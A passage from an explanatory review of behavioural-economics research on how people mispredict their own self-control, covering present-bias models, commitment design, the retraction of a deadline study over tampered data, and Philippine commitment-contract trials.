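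Pupils' own forecasts still helped predict whether they would smoke, at least before they smoked daily. *The role of smoking intentions in predicting future smoking among youth* (Wakefield, Kloska and colleagues, 2004) describes earlier work on the same survey, which compared pupils who expected to smoke with pupils who expected not to. Among those who had never smoked, 15% of the pupils who expected not to smoke were smoking at the follow-up, against 45% of those who expected to. Among the lightest smokers, the gap was much smaller, at 42% against 58%. Among pupils who already smoked at least one cigarette a day, expectations did not improve the prediction once the researchers knew how much each pupil smoked.

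In their own analysis, Wakefield and colleagues counted only pupils who said they would "definitely" not be smoking as having a firm intention. With all levels of smoking experience combined, this intention was associated with less smoking later. The effect was modest compared with that of past smoking, and only about 62% of the pupils with complete answers at the start were still in the sample after five to six years. If those who dropped out smoked more than those who stayed, the pupils' forecasts were less accurate than the data suggest.

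The Institute of Medicine attributes the gap to young people underestimating how addictive nicotine is. This fits the cold-to-hot account well, since a pupil who smokes at weekends has probably never felt a strong craving. But people of that age change jobs, friends and cities over five years, and some may have come to like smoking more than they expected, or to mind it less. The survey can't separate pupils who tried to stop and failed from those who no longer wanted to.

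In another well-known study, *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked 35 male students at Berkeley hypothetical questions about sex. Some of the men answered both when calm and when sexually aroused. Asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose history they did not know, the men averaged 88 on a scale from 0 to 100 when calm and 69 when aroused. Their answers to factual questions about pregnancy and infection hardly differed between the two states. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers predict behaviour better, but they acknowledge that they can't tell because they did not observe what anyone did, so the study is only partly relevant here.

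### Embarrassment, curiosity and generosity

Hunger, pain and nicotine craving are physical pressures. Researchers have less evidence on whether people also misjudge the social pressure they face when they have to speak up in a meeting or give away money.

Nordgren describes an experiment on fear by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005). The researchers asked students whether they would perform an embarrassing mime in front of their class a week later for a small sum of money. When the week was up, they gave those who had agreed the chance to do it, and far fewer were willing. Nordgren gives no numbers, so his account shows that the students overestimated their willingness, but not by how much.

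As he describes it, the design also favours the result. The researchers returned only to the students who had said yes, and they could change their minds in only one direction. Some of those who had refused might have been willing on the day, but nobody asked them, so their errors don't appear. A student may also have learned something during the week, such as that none of her friends had agreed. Even so, random wavering alone should not have left so few volunteers.

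In 2007, Nordgren believed this was the only published study to find an empathy gap outside visceral states, and he called the extension to other emotions tentative. Related findings already existed. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who had tried the quiz and wanted to know the answers. Ariely and Loewenstein cite work showing that people who don't own an object underestimate how much money they would want for it if they did. Neither curiosity nor ownership is a bodily need, and neither involves much stress, so the failure to imagine a changed state seems to extend beyond hunger and craving.

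People can also overestimate their own generosity, which needn't involve any strong feeling. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked Cornell students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. The students guessed on average that 56% of their fellow students would buy at least one, while 83% expected to do so themselves. After the sale, 43% reported having bought one. In a second study, students expected to give $2.44 of a five-dollar payment to charity and expected others to give $1.83. Students who faced the actual choice gave $1.53.

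The students' predictions were off by 40 points for their own purchases and by 13 for other people's. They evidently had a fair idea of how people behave around charity sales but did not apply it to themselves. A hot state seems unlikely to explain this, since people don't crave keeping a few dollars the way a smoker craves a cigarette. More likely, people think too well of their own character, which is a different error from failing to imagine how a drive will feel.

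Some of the 40-point gap may not be sincere error. A student can look kind by saying she will buy a daffodil, without having to follow through, and on the day she may never have walked past the stall. The donation study avoids the problem of missed opportunity, since everyone who had to choose had the money, but participants could still have overstated their generosity to look kind.

### Dull work and the gym

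The cleanest test of how well people predict their own choices uses tedious work. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) paid about a hundred people at Berkeley to transcribe text. Participants chose how many transcriptions they wanted to do at various rates of pay, sometimes for that day and sometimes for a later date. They also predicted how many they would choose to do when a later date arrived.

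This design let the researchers distinguish changed preferences from wrong forecasts, which was not possible in the snack study. People's preferences have changed if they want to do less work once it is immediate, and their forecasts were wrong if they predicted doing more than they then chose. Participants did want less work when it was immediate. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that participants valued later payoffs at about 0.83 of immediate ones, beyond any ordinary discount for delay. The factor implied by participants' predictions was close to 1, the value for someone without present bias, so on average moderately present-biased people predicted as if they had almost no present bias.

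New information probably does not explain the result, because the task was simple and people had done it before. But the bias was mild, and so was the pressure, since nobody was in pain or afraid and the sums were small. Some people may also have foreseen their reluctance quite well, which an average would not show. The experiment does show that people can overlook their own dislike of immediate effort, even when they know the task and have no strong emotion to imagine.

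*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) found the same kind of error in ordinary life. The study followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Over their whole membership, they paid about $600 more than they would have with passes. In a separate survey, health-club members expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice as often as the members in the records went.

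The contracts alone don't prove that members mispredicted how often they would go. Someone may choose a flat fee to avoid thinking about money at each visit, or as a sensible precaution against her own weakness, hoping that free visits will get her out of the house. The survey makes these explanations less likely, though its respondents were not the members whose visits the clubs recorded. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the leading explanation, but they leave open whether people overrate their self-control or their efficiency, meaning how easily they will fit exercise into the day.

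Gym members could also have protected themselves easily by cancelling. Those on monthly contracts paid more than annual members for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to still be enrolled after a year. Some no doubt loved the gym, but the records show that others kept paying for months after they had stopped going. People who keep expecting to cancel next month lose more by overestimating their own diligence than by disliking exercise.

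### Where the gap is widest, and whether experience narrows it

These gaps are not consistently smaller in social life and work than in studies of bodily drives. The students' forecast of their own charity was as far off as any in the studies of drives, and the gym members' forecast was no better. The gap is widest when a forecast has no consequences for the person making it, describes something she would be proud of, and concerns a small effort or pleasure that she can always put off or allow herself just once. It is narrower when people predict what somebody else will do. The hungry planners in Amsterdam also came close to what they later did, but 78% of them had planned an unhealthy snack, so they had little room to be wrong.

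The evidence is mixed on whether experience improves these predictions. Nordgren reports that in Christensen-Szalanski's study, women who already had children misjudged their tolerance for pain just as much as first-time mothers. In a far larger sample, Kpéa and colleagues found that among women who had preferred to avoid neuraxial analgesia, first-time mothers were 1.4 times as likely to end up with it as women who had given birth before. First labours are usually longer, so the first-time mothers may have had a harder time rather than predicted less accurately. But women who had given birth before were also more likely to plan to avoid it and kept to that plan more often, as we would expect if at least some of them had learned how they cope.

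Pain may be easier to learn about than temptation. Read and van Leeuwen mention an experiment in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. The participants in their own study, by contrast, had surely eaten thousands of snacks, and Read and van Leeuwen chose snacks because the situation was so ordinary. Twelve of Ariely and Loewenstein's students answered the questions calm, then aroused, then calm again, with at least a day between sessions. Their second set of calm answers did not differ measurably from the first, so the recent experience of arousal did not measurably correct their calm predictions, though twelve men are too few to rule out a small effect.

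These results fit the earlier suggestion that people plan better when they count their past lapses. A gym member with three years of visits could have divided her fees by her attendance to see what she paid per visit. Among daily smokers, the number of cigarettes they smoked predicted their later smoking, and their own expectations did not improve the prediction. The Cornell students predicted their classmates' behavior much more accurately than their own, because they could not consult their classmates' intentions and had to rely on what people usually do.

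## What models predict when an overconfident person writes a commitment

A person who forecasts her own behaviour badly can still write a good commitment if she leaves a wide margin for error or lets a stricter friend set the terms. Economists have worked out when a wrong forecast leads to a bad rule, using models in which a person underestimates a temptation and designs a rule for the weaker one she expects.

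### Present bias in symbols

The models start with people who change their minds when the time comes to act. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), imagine asking people in February to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect nearly everyone to choose the seven hours, but most people to put the work off if they can choose again on the morning of 1 April. Someone who discounted the future at a steady rate would never switch, because a two-week delay would matter to her as much in February as in April.

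Present bias, which Read and van Leeuwen used to explain why people who had planned on fruit took an unhealthy snack instead, also accounts for this switch. In the models, a person multiplies everything that isn't immediate by a factor β, which is below 1. In February both dates are in the future, so the person multiplies the hours on both by β, and seven look better than eight. On 1 April the seven hours count in full, while the later eight count as 8β, which is less than seven if β is below 0.875.

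The general formula, which Sarver (2024) gives in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, is

U₀ = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is a person's satisfaction today, u₁ is her satisfaction tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary, steady impatience. The examples below set δ to 1, so only β matters.

People also have a belief about their own β, written β̂ ("beta-hat"). O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, use it to define degrees of self-knowledge. A sophisticated person has β̂ equal to β. A naive person has β̂ equal to 1, so she thinks she will have no present bias in future. A partially naive person's β̂ lies between β and 1.

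Suppose yielding to a temptation brings a benefit b now and a cost c later. When tempted, the person resists if βc is at least b. Beforehand, she expects to resist if β̂c is at least b. If b falls between βc and β̂c, she will yield to a temptation she expected to resist without help.

In the model, restraint bias corresponds to a β̂ higher than β. The model does not require hunger or craving, but *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2009) points out that its version also fits a person in a hot state, who wants something more strongly than she approved of beforehand. A low β can therefore represent a strong craving or plain impatience. The model does not explain why calm people misjudge their cravings, but it shows what follows from the size of their mistake.

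### A penalty that is slightly too hopeful

Suppose a man who is giving up smoking is invited to a party. A cigarette there would give him a benefit of 8 at the time and a harm of 10 later, in health and regret. His β is 0.5, but he believes it is 0.75. At the party he will count the later harm as only 5, so he will smoke. He expects to count it as 7.5, which is also less than 8, so he correctly predicts that he will smoke unless he does something to prevent it.

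He promises to pay a friend some money later if he smokes. For a penalty p to stop him, β(c + p) must be at least b, so he needs a penalty of b/β − c = 16 − 10 = 6. But he believes his β is β̂, so he sets the penalty at b/β̂ − c = 10.67 − 10 = 0.67. At the party, the later harm from smoking and the penalty add up to 10.67, which he discounts to 5.33. That is less than the benefit of 8, so he smokes and owes the money. By the standards he held before the party, he ends up at 8 − 10 − 0.67 = −2.67. He would have ended up at −2 with no commitment, and at 0 with a penalty of 6, because he would not have smoked.

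The man overestimates β by half, but his penalty is only a ninth of what he needs. The harm from smoking already provides most of the deterrent, and the penalty has to supply the rest. He thinks a harm and penalty totaling 10.67 will stop him from smoking, but the total has to be 16, and the penalty has to make up the whole difference. Even if he tripled the penalty as a precaution, he would still smoke.

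Heidhues and Kőszegi prove a more general version of this result. In their model, a person who is certain of a β̂ that is even slightly too high always chooses a penalty that fails. Among people who choose a penalty, those whose beliefs are closest to the truth do worst, because they incur the largest penalties. The table applies this to the smoker, whose true β stays at 0.5.

| What he believes β is | Penalty he chooses | Does he smoke? | Where he ends up |
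|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | None | Yes | −2 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | Yes | −2.67 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | Yes | −5.33 |
| 0.51 | 5.69 | Yes | −7.69 |
| 0.5 | 6 | No | 0 |

Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that teaching people about their weakness can leave them worse off if they still underestimate it. In their example, a man buys a small packet of crisps to limit how much he eats during a football match. At half-time he drives to the supermarket for more, so he still gains the weight and also misses the start of the second half.

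This result depends on some strict assumptions. The smoker is certain that a penalty of 0.67 will stop him, so he expects never to incur it, and a penalty of 6 or 60 would suit him equally well. Heidhues and Kőszegi give him a reason to prefer the smallest by assuming that stricter penalties are harder to arrange, as when a gambler has to get herself barred from more casinos. They also acknowledge that if people can choose only among a few fixed penalties, someone who is nearly right will often pick one that is strict enough.

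Doubt about β can also protect him, but only if he considers the true value possible. Suppose that arranging a penalty costs a tenth of its size whether or not he smokes, and that he thinks β is either 0.5 or 0.75. A penalty of 6 costs him 0.6 for certain. A penalty of 0.67 costs him 0.07, plus 2.67 if β is 0.5. He should choose the larger penalty if he thinks there is more than a one in five chance that β is 0.5. But if he is sure that β is between 0.6 and 0.8, he will at most choose a penalty of 3.33, which is enough for a β of 0.6 but still too small.

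The sharp drop just before full self-knowledge also disappears if people dislike the struggle of resisting. Heidhues and Kőszegi show this by adapting a model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which temptation is unpleasant even for someone who resists it. A larger penalty makes the cigarette less tempting, so the smoker has a reason to set more than the bare minimum, and he can choose a large enough penalty even if he is somewhat overconfident.

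### Learning from a broken rule

After paying the penalty, the smoker should know that his β is below 0.75. But if he revises his belief to 0.6, his next attempt will also fail, at twice the cost. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that their analysis depends on people either never fully learning this or learning it in general but still underestimating each new temptation. Ali, in *Learning Self-Control*, shows that even someone who draws rational conclusions from experience may permanently remain only partly aware of her temptations. But Ali also finds that in a standard model of saving, present-biased people do become fully aware through experience. Whether β̂ stays too high therefore depends on what people's choices let them observe.

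Full awareness of her present bias can also harm a person who cannot bind herself. Suppose a woman counts later pleasure at half its value (a β of 0.5) and owns a bottle of wine that would give her 4 units of pleasure this year, 7 next year and 13 the year after. If she is naive, she compares 4 now with half of 13 and waits. Next year she compares 7 with half of 13, opens the bottle and gets 7. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will open it next year, so waiting is worth only half of 7 to her, and she opens it now for 4. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when the reward comes at once and the cost comes later, a small present bias can do severe harm only to sophisticated people.

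### Ambitious plans that never start

An overconfident person may also fail to adopt any commitment because she intends to adopt a better one later. *Choice and Procrastination* models people who choose both which task to do and when to do it. For commitments, the tasks could be two ways of controlling spending. A standing order into a savings account takes 5 units of effort to set up and brings a benefit of 6 every week afterwards. A detailed household budget takes 20 units of effort and brings a benefit of 12 a week.

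Suppose someone has the smoker's numbers, a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.75. If she can only set up the standing order, she does it today. Waiting a week would make the effort feel 2.5 units lighter, but she would lose a week's benefit, which she values at 3. If she can also choose the budget, she plans to draw that up instead, because it is worth much more in the long run. But waiting a week makes that effort feel 10 units lighter, and she values the lost benefit at only 6, so she waits. She expects to start next week, when she thinks waiting will make the effort feel 5 units lighter but lose her a benefit she values at 9. Next week she reasons the same way, and she ends up doing neither.

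O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude from their model that an attractive extra option can lead people to do nothing, and that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over unimportant ones, because important goals inspire more ambitious plans. They suggest that workers might join a company pension scheme at once if it offered a single investment, but keep putting it off if they had to choose among many. These effects require present bias, some naivety and a choice of options, and importance does not always make delay worse. Where those conditions hold, an ambitious draft may mean that no rule ever takes effect.

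### Keeping discretion

In the smoking example, yielding was always a mistake by the man's earlier standards. With many rules, some occasions justify an exception, so the person writing the rule has to decide whether to leave herself discretion.

Suppose a woman is considering a rule against drinking on weeknights. A drink does her 10 units of harm later, and its immediate benefit, s, is equally likely to take any value from 0, on a dull Tuesday, to 14, at an old friend's farewell. By her own calm standards she should drink when s is above 10, which happens on 29% of evenings. Her β is 0.5 and her β̂ is 0.75.

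If she leaves the decision to the evening itself, she will drink whenever s is above βc = 5, which happens on 64% of evenings. She expects to drink only when s is above β̂c = 7.5, which happens on 46% of evenings. So she expects some lapses, but fewer than will happen.

On each evening when s is between 5 and 10, she loses the difference between 10 and s. Averaged over all evenings, she loses 0.89 under discretion, compared with always making the right choice, but she expects to lose only 0.22. A rigid ban would make her miss the drinks that were worth having, an average loss of 0.57. She therefore chooses discretion, but she would have done better with the ban.

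To make her drink only when s is above 10, a fee for breaking the rule would have to be 10, which is half of 20. She would then drink on exactly the right evenings, but she would owe the fee 29% of the time, an average of 2.86 per evening. This is much worse than either a ban or discretion, unless the money goes to someone she is glad to give it to.

She could do better by letting someone else judge the exceptions. Suppose a friend can reliably tell whether an occasion deserves a drink, and asking him takes 1 unit of trouble. She would ask only on the 29% of evenings that qualify, because he would refuse on the others, so her average loss would be 0.29. That is lower than her actual loss under either the ban or discretion. But she expects to lose only 0.22 under discretion, so she won't choose this arrangement. Overconfidence can make people turn down outside checks even when the checks take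 little trouble.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) study such checks in a general setting, where one party delegates spending to another who knows more but wants to spend too much. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule combines a limit with an escape clause. The spender chooses freely up to the limit and can request an audit to go beyond it, receiving whatever amount the audit shows to be justified. If audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only middling requests. But that rule depends on promises its writer will want to break once she knows the facts. If she can't bind herself to keep them, a limit with an escape clause is again best whenever auditing is worth its cost.

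One example is Germany's fiscal rule. Until 2010, the government could depart from it when the economy was out of balance. The newer clause covers natural disasters and emergencies outside the government's control, and requires parliament's approval and a repayment plan. Outsiders can verify a flood much more easily than an economic imbalance.

### When a plain limit is best

Often only the person herself knows how much she needs something, so nobody else can judge whether an exception is justified. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out the best rule for this case. A person divides her income between now and later. Before choosing, she learns how much she needs the money now, which they call a taste shock. Her earlier self wants her to respond to real needs, but her tempted self will overspend regardless. The earlier self cannot see the shock, but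 she can remove options in advance.

They find that if needs have an upper limit, the best rule always includes a minimum amount of saving. When β is 0.5, the tempted self spends as the earlier self would if the need were twice as large. Suppose needs range from 0.5 to 1.5. A tempted person whose need is 1 then wants to spend as if it were 2. No possible need would justify spending that much, so the earlier self loses nothing by forbidding it.

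A person with a stronger bias needs a higher savings minimum. Suppose she has 100 euros each month, needs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and logarithmic utility. If her β is 0.5, her best rule is to save at least 50 euros, and she will then save exactly 50 every month. If she wrongly believes her β is 0.75, she will set the minimum at about 45 euros. She will expect to save only the minimum in 60% of months, but will do so in 90%.

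This mistake does her little harm, because the looser limit still gives her about 94% of the improvement that the best rule would have brought over no rule. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that their harsh result relies on an all-or-nothing choice. A smoker either lights up or doesn't, so a penalty that is slightly too small may achieve nothing. Spending, by contrast, comes in degrees, so a limit that is slightly too loose still prevents the worst of it. Overconfidence should therefore do most damage to commitments that a single lapse can destroy.

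Overconfidence also does more damage when the rule includes an emergency allowance that nobody checks. Suppose the person's need is 0.8 in ordinary months and 1.2 in emergencies. Amador and colleagues show that separate allowances are then worth having only if β is at least the ratio of the smaller need to the larger, here 0.67. A person with a β of 0.5 should therefore give herself the same allowance every month. But she believes her β is 0.75, so she adds a larger allowance for emergencies and sets it so that she expects to only just refrain from claiming it in an ordinary month. Because her bias is stronger than she thinks, she claims it every month.

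Amador and colleagues also give an exact condition under which the best rule is just a limit, with free choice on one side and no exceptions on the other. The chance of a need must not fall too steeply as needs get larger. When β is 0.5, a need 1% larger may be at most about 3% less likely. When β is 0.9, it may be about 11% less likely, so nearly any pattern of needs qualifies if the bias is mild. If the chance falls more steeply, the person can do better by also forbidding some middling amounts, because most of those who would have chosen these amounts then choose a smaller one and only a few choose a larger one. In some cases the best rule makes people waste money to use an option, as the drinking fee did. Amador and colleagues call this "money burning".

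### When discretion is the better choice

If the weeknight drinker's present bias were milder, with β above 0.6, and everything else in the example stayed the same, she would do better with discretion than with a ban. Someone whose β is 0.7 but who thinks it is 0.9 is overconfident and still chooses correctly. In this example, overconfidence leads to the wrong rule only when her true β is below 0.6 and her believed β is above it.

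Larger and more frequent surprises have the same effect. If the best evenings were worth 16 instead of 14, the drinker would lose 1.13 on average under a ban and only 0.78 under discretion, even with a β of 0.5. The ban is only narrowly better in the original example, and discretion becomes better once the best evenings are worth more than 15.

Extreme needs can reverse the result. Amador and colleagues show this for needs that follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large needs are rare but always possible, however large. When β is 0.5, the best rule is no limit at all if needs twice as large are less than four times as rare, and one fixed amount if they are rarer than that. A person whose β is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.75 puts the dividing line at sixteen times as rare instead of four. If needs twice as large are between four and sixteen times as rare, she gives herself complete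 freedom when she should have none.

Governments face a similar problem when they write fiscal rules. Halac and Yared observe that no constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. A person's refusal to commit is therefore weak evidence that she is overconfident. Laibson (2015) relates the demand for commitment to how naive people are, which is a mistake about oneself, but also to three factors that are not: how much the cost of acting varies from day to day, how costly delay is and what commitment itself costs.

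### What the models assume

All these calculations assume values for β and β̂, and the examples here use a strong bias to make the effects easy to see. Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at about 0.83 in an experiment with tedious work, which would be high enough for the smoker at the party to resist without any penalty. The models also don't determine which values apply to a particular temptation. The drinker's best rule changes at a β of 0.6, so an adviser who didn't know whether the drinker's β was 0.5 or 0.7 couldn't tell her whether to adopt the ban.

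The verdicts are also based on the earlier self's preferences. Heidhues and Kőszegi give no weight to what the tempted self wants. O'Donoghue and Rabin also consider this long-run view the natural one in most situations, but they say that few of their comparisons depend on it, because in most of them one outcome is at least roughly better from every point in time at which the person might judge it. At the party, the smoker would have said that he gained, since 8 now outweighs a later harm that felt like 5. Taking the long-run view seems reasonable for cigarettes, but it is less obviously right for a woman who asks for pain relief during labour.

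Finally, the overconfident person in these models writes the rule, faces the temptation and bears the consequences alone. Amador and colleagues apply their results to citizens who limit what their government may spend, with β measuring how far the two disagree. But the citizens are restraining someone else, and they know how biased the government is. These models do not describe how a group would settle on a rule for itself if only some members were overconfident about how the group would behave under pressure.

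## Experiments in which people chose their own commitments

The smoker in the model set himself a penalty only one-ninth as large as he needed. Researchers have tested whether real people make this mistake by letting them set their own terms and then holding them to those terms, with money or grades at stake.

For more than twenty years the standard evidence was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), which reported that people willingly set themselves deadlines with penalties and work better under them, but choose worse deadlines than an outsider would. The models predict this pattern for people who know they procrastinate but underestimate how much. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper in September 2026, after two economists failed to replicate one of its experiments and a separate team concluded that someone had tampered with the data.

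### The deadline study and its retraction

In the paper's first main study, 99 professionals taking a course at MIT each had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class set their own deadlines and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. They had no practical reason to choose early deadlines, because they could hand work in early anyway and nobody would get feedback before the course ended. According to Ariely and Wertenbroch, only 27% put all three deadlines on the last day, and the class with fixed deadlines got grades about three points higher.

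In the other main study, 60 students had three weeks to find errors planted in three meaningless texts. They earned 10 cents for each error and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Reportedly, students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, followed by students who set their own deadlines, then students with a single final deadline.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*. The original instructions were no longer available, so they prepared new texts, moved the task online, and doubled both the pay and the late penalty. The three groups hardly differed in how many errors they found, how late they were or how much they earned. In the version published in July 2026, Hyndman and Bisin call the effects of the deadlines negligible. Only about four in ten participants submitted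 all three texts, whereas the original paper implied that everyone had finished.

The researchers had reasons to trust their data. Participants who found many errors in one text also found many in the others, and those who reported spending longer found more errors. An almost identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier had given nearly the same results. But the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect effects as large as those in the original paper. With about 40 people in a group, they could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so deadlines may still help a little.

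Hyndman had held data files from the original studies since 2006 and gave them in 2023 to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they concluded that someone had severely tampered with the proofreading data or made them up. The groups with weekly deadlines and a single deadline differed by 2.5 standard deviations in the number of errors found, a larger gap than the one in height between men and women. Of the 20 participants with a single deadline, 18 had found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts as another participant. Participants who said they liked the task were no more likely to find it interesting. Only 12% of participants' estimates of the minutes they had spent were round numbers, compared with 85% in the replication.

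According to a note by Hyndman and Bisin, Ariely objected in 2024 that the files might not contain the actual data. Simonsohn and colleagues answer that they could use the files to reproduce every average in the paper's chart of the proofreading results.

*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* examines the final grades from the MIT course. In the class with fixed deadlines, every grade followed a simple formula. In the class whose students set their own deadlines, 13 of 49 grades departed from it, always by a whole number of points, and 12 of the 13 changes favoured the hypothesis. Without these changes, the students who had spaced out their own deadlines no longer did about as well as the class with fixed ones. An earlier draft of the paper about the course contained a statistic that matches the unaltered grades, so *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* concludes that the changes were made after that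 paper was first submitted. It refers to whoever made them only as "the data tamperer".

Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering convincing and wrote that much or all of the data, and therefore the results, are false. He said that he had never had the data, and he asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update* (2026), dated 7 August, Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that neither his records nor his memory were sufficient to answer the questions about them. He said he would help correct the record and cooperate with the journal. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) quotes him saying in a video of 31 August that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened.

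Another journal had already retracted one paper Ariely co-authored, and journals have attached expressions of concern to two more, according to Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's list does not include the Berkeley study of sexual arousal that he wrote with Loewenstein.

The retraction removes the evidence that self-chosen deadlines improve work and that people choose them badly, but the claim that people want deadlines does not depend on the withdrawn data. In the replication, participants in one group could choose whether to set binding deadlines, and about nine in ten set one for each text. On average, these fell 12, 8 and 4 days before the final date. A deadline could only cost them money, since they could work early without one. *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020) had found the same strong demand among students, but no increase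 in the number who completed their tasks.

Wertenbroch also stresses that other studies have found demand for commitment. But if neither chosen nor imposed deadlines made a measurable difference to the work, the proofreading task can't show that the chosen ones were too loose. Evidence on whether people choose commitments that are too weak has to come from field trials in which they staked their own money, pay or access to their savings.

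### Locking up savings

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial in which a Philippine bank offered 710 current and former clients an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a goal they had set. Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average balances had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

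Many of the accounts behind this average were nearly empty. Half of the clients made no deposit after the first, and of the 62 who had chosen to save up to a particular sum, only six reached it within a year. The account restricted withdrawals but did not require deposits, so it did not address the problem of people who struggle to set money aside each week.

John (2016), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a savings account with a Philippine bank. Marketers visited low-income households and helped each one plan how to save for a coming expense, such as school fees or house repairs. The typical goal was 2,400 pesos, a little more than a typical household's weekly income, saved in weekly instalments over three to six months. A random half of the sample could then turn the plan into a contract. A client who fell three instalments behind would lose the account and pay charity a penalty that the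 client had set in advance.

Of the 423 people who received this offer, 114 (27%) accepted. Eighty percent of them chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed, which was 150 or 250 pesos depending on the goal, and 55% defaulted. Even so, the offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos after penalties, while people in the control group saved an average of 27 pesos.

Bad luck does not seem to explain most of the defaults. Clients generally either stopped as soon as they had paid the opening balance or completed the whole plan, and sudden illness or lost work would probably have stopped more of them halfway. The contract also let clients quit without a penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move away from the area, but nobody used this clause. Some clients may have thought that 150 pesos was not worth the paperwork, but they evidently did not treat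 the clause as an easy way to quit, perhaps because it named events that the bank could check.

John arranged for people to sign in calm conditions. The bank collected the opening balance a week later, so people paid nothing on the day they signed. The delay also let them back out for free, and 45 of the 159 who signed never paid the opening balance.

John's explanation is that many clients knew they had a problem with saving but underestimated it, and so chose a penalty too small to keep them saving. This is the smoker's mistake, and a small penalty that fails leaves a person worse off than no penalty. Clients may instead have taken the minimum for the bank's recommendation. Or they may have chosen a low penalty because they feared they would default, which is the opposite of overconfidence. The bank also could not collect more than a client had deposited. Anyone who quit after depositing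 only the smallest opening balance could lose no more than that, so a higher penalty would have made little difference in the weeks when most defaulters stopped.

To test her explanation, John estimated how well people knew their own weakness. She asked them to choose between a sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same sums in one month and two months. She classed people as present-biased if they were less patient in the first choice than in the second. She also asked how they would ideally spread ten restaurant vouchers over two years, and how they would be tempted to spread them. Present-biased people who reported strong temptation were less likely to sign the contract, and less likely to default if they did sign.

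This supports her account, but the measure is rough. John used people's choices between sums of money to class 17% of them as present-biased and 19% as biased towards the future. Economists have no strong reason to expect so many future-biased people, so some answers were probably careless or depended on whether the household needed cash that week. John also found some support for two other causes of default: excessive optimism about income and conflict within the household.

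### Staking money on quitting

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract for quitting smoking. Marketers from a Philippine bank approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group an account called CARES. Those who accepted deposited at least 50 pesos (about a dollar) and could add more every week, usually when a collector visited. Six months later they were due to take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back without interest. If they failed or did not turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

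Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) signed up. Ninety percent of them opened it with the minimum deposit, but most added to it. The average balance grew to about 550 pesos, which was a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. About two thirds of those who signed up failed the test.

Those who passed had nearly 1,080 pesos at stake by then, while those who failed had 277. The larger balances may be a result of not smoking rather than its cause, because clients decided each week whether to deposit more. Someone who had started smoking again had good reason to stop paying into an account they were going to lose. By the halfway point, only about one in ten of those who would fail were still making deposits.

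The contract also let smokers decide how much to stake, even as their resolve weakened. A smoker who signed when he felt confident committed himself to a dollar. Any larger stake depended on later decisions, some of which he could make while craving a cigarette.

Twelve months after the start, the bank gave a surprise test, with no money at stake. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, and smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. The ranges reflect different ways Giné and colleagues counted people who did not take the test. The effect was large compared with that of most help for smokers, and it lasted after the contract had ended.

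The contract cannot have produced all of the effect, though. Only 21 people both signed it and passed the later test, which is 2.7% of the 781 who were offered it. Even if none of them would have quit otherwise, that is less than the lowest estimate of the effect. The rest may be chance, since the estimates have wide margins of error, or the offer may have prompted some smokers to quit without signing, a possibility Giné and colleagues raise.

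The table compares the three trials. The last row shows an account that John also offered to a quarter of her sample. It only restricted withdrawals, much like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

| Trial and contract | Accepted the offer | What clients staked | How many fell short | Average effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, restricted withdrawals | 28% | Access to their deposits | 50% made no deposit after the first | Balances up 81 percentage points in a year |
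| Giné and colleagues, deposit on quitting | 11% | About 550 pesos on average | 66% failed the test at six months | 3.4 to 5.7 points more quit at twelve months |
| John, fixed instalments | 27% | A penalty; 80% chose the minimum | 55% defaulted | Savings up 429 pesos |
| John, restricted withdrawals | 42% | Access to their deposits | 79% made no deposit after the first | Savings up 148 pesos |

### Typing for pay and visiting the doctor

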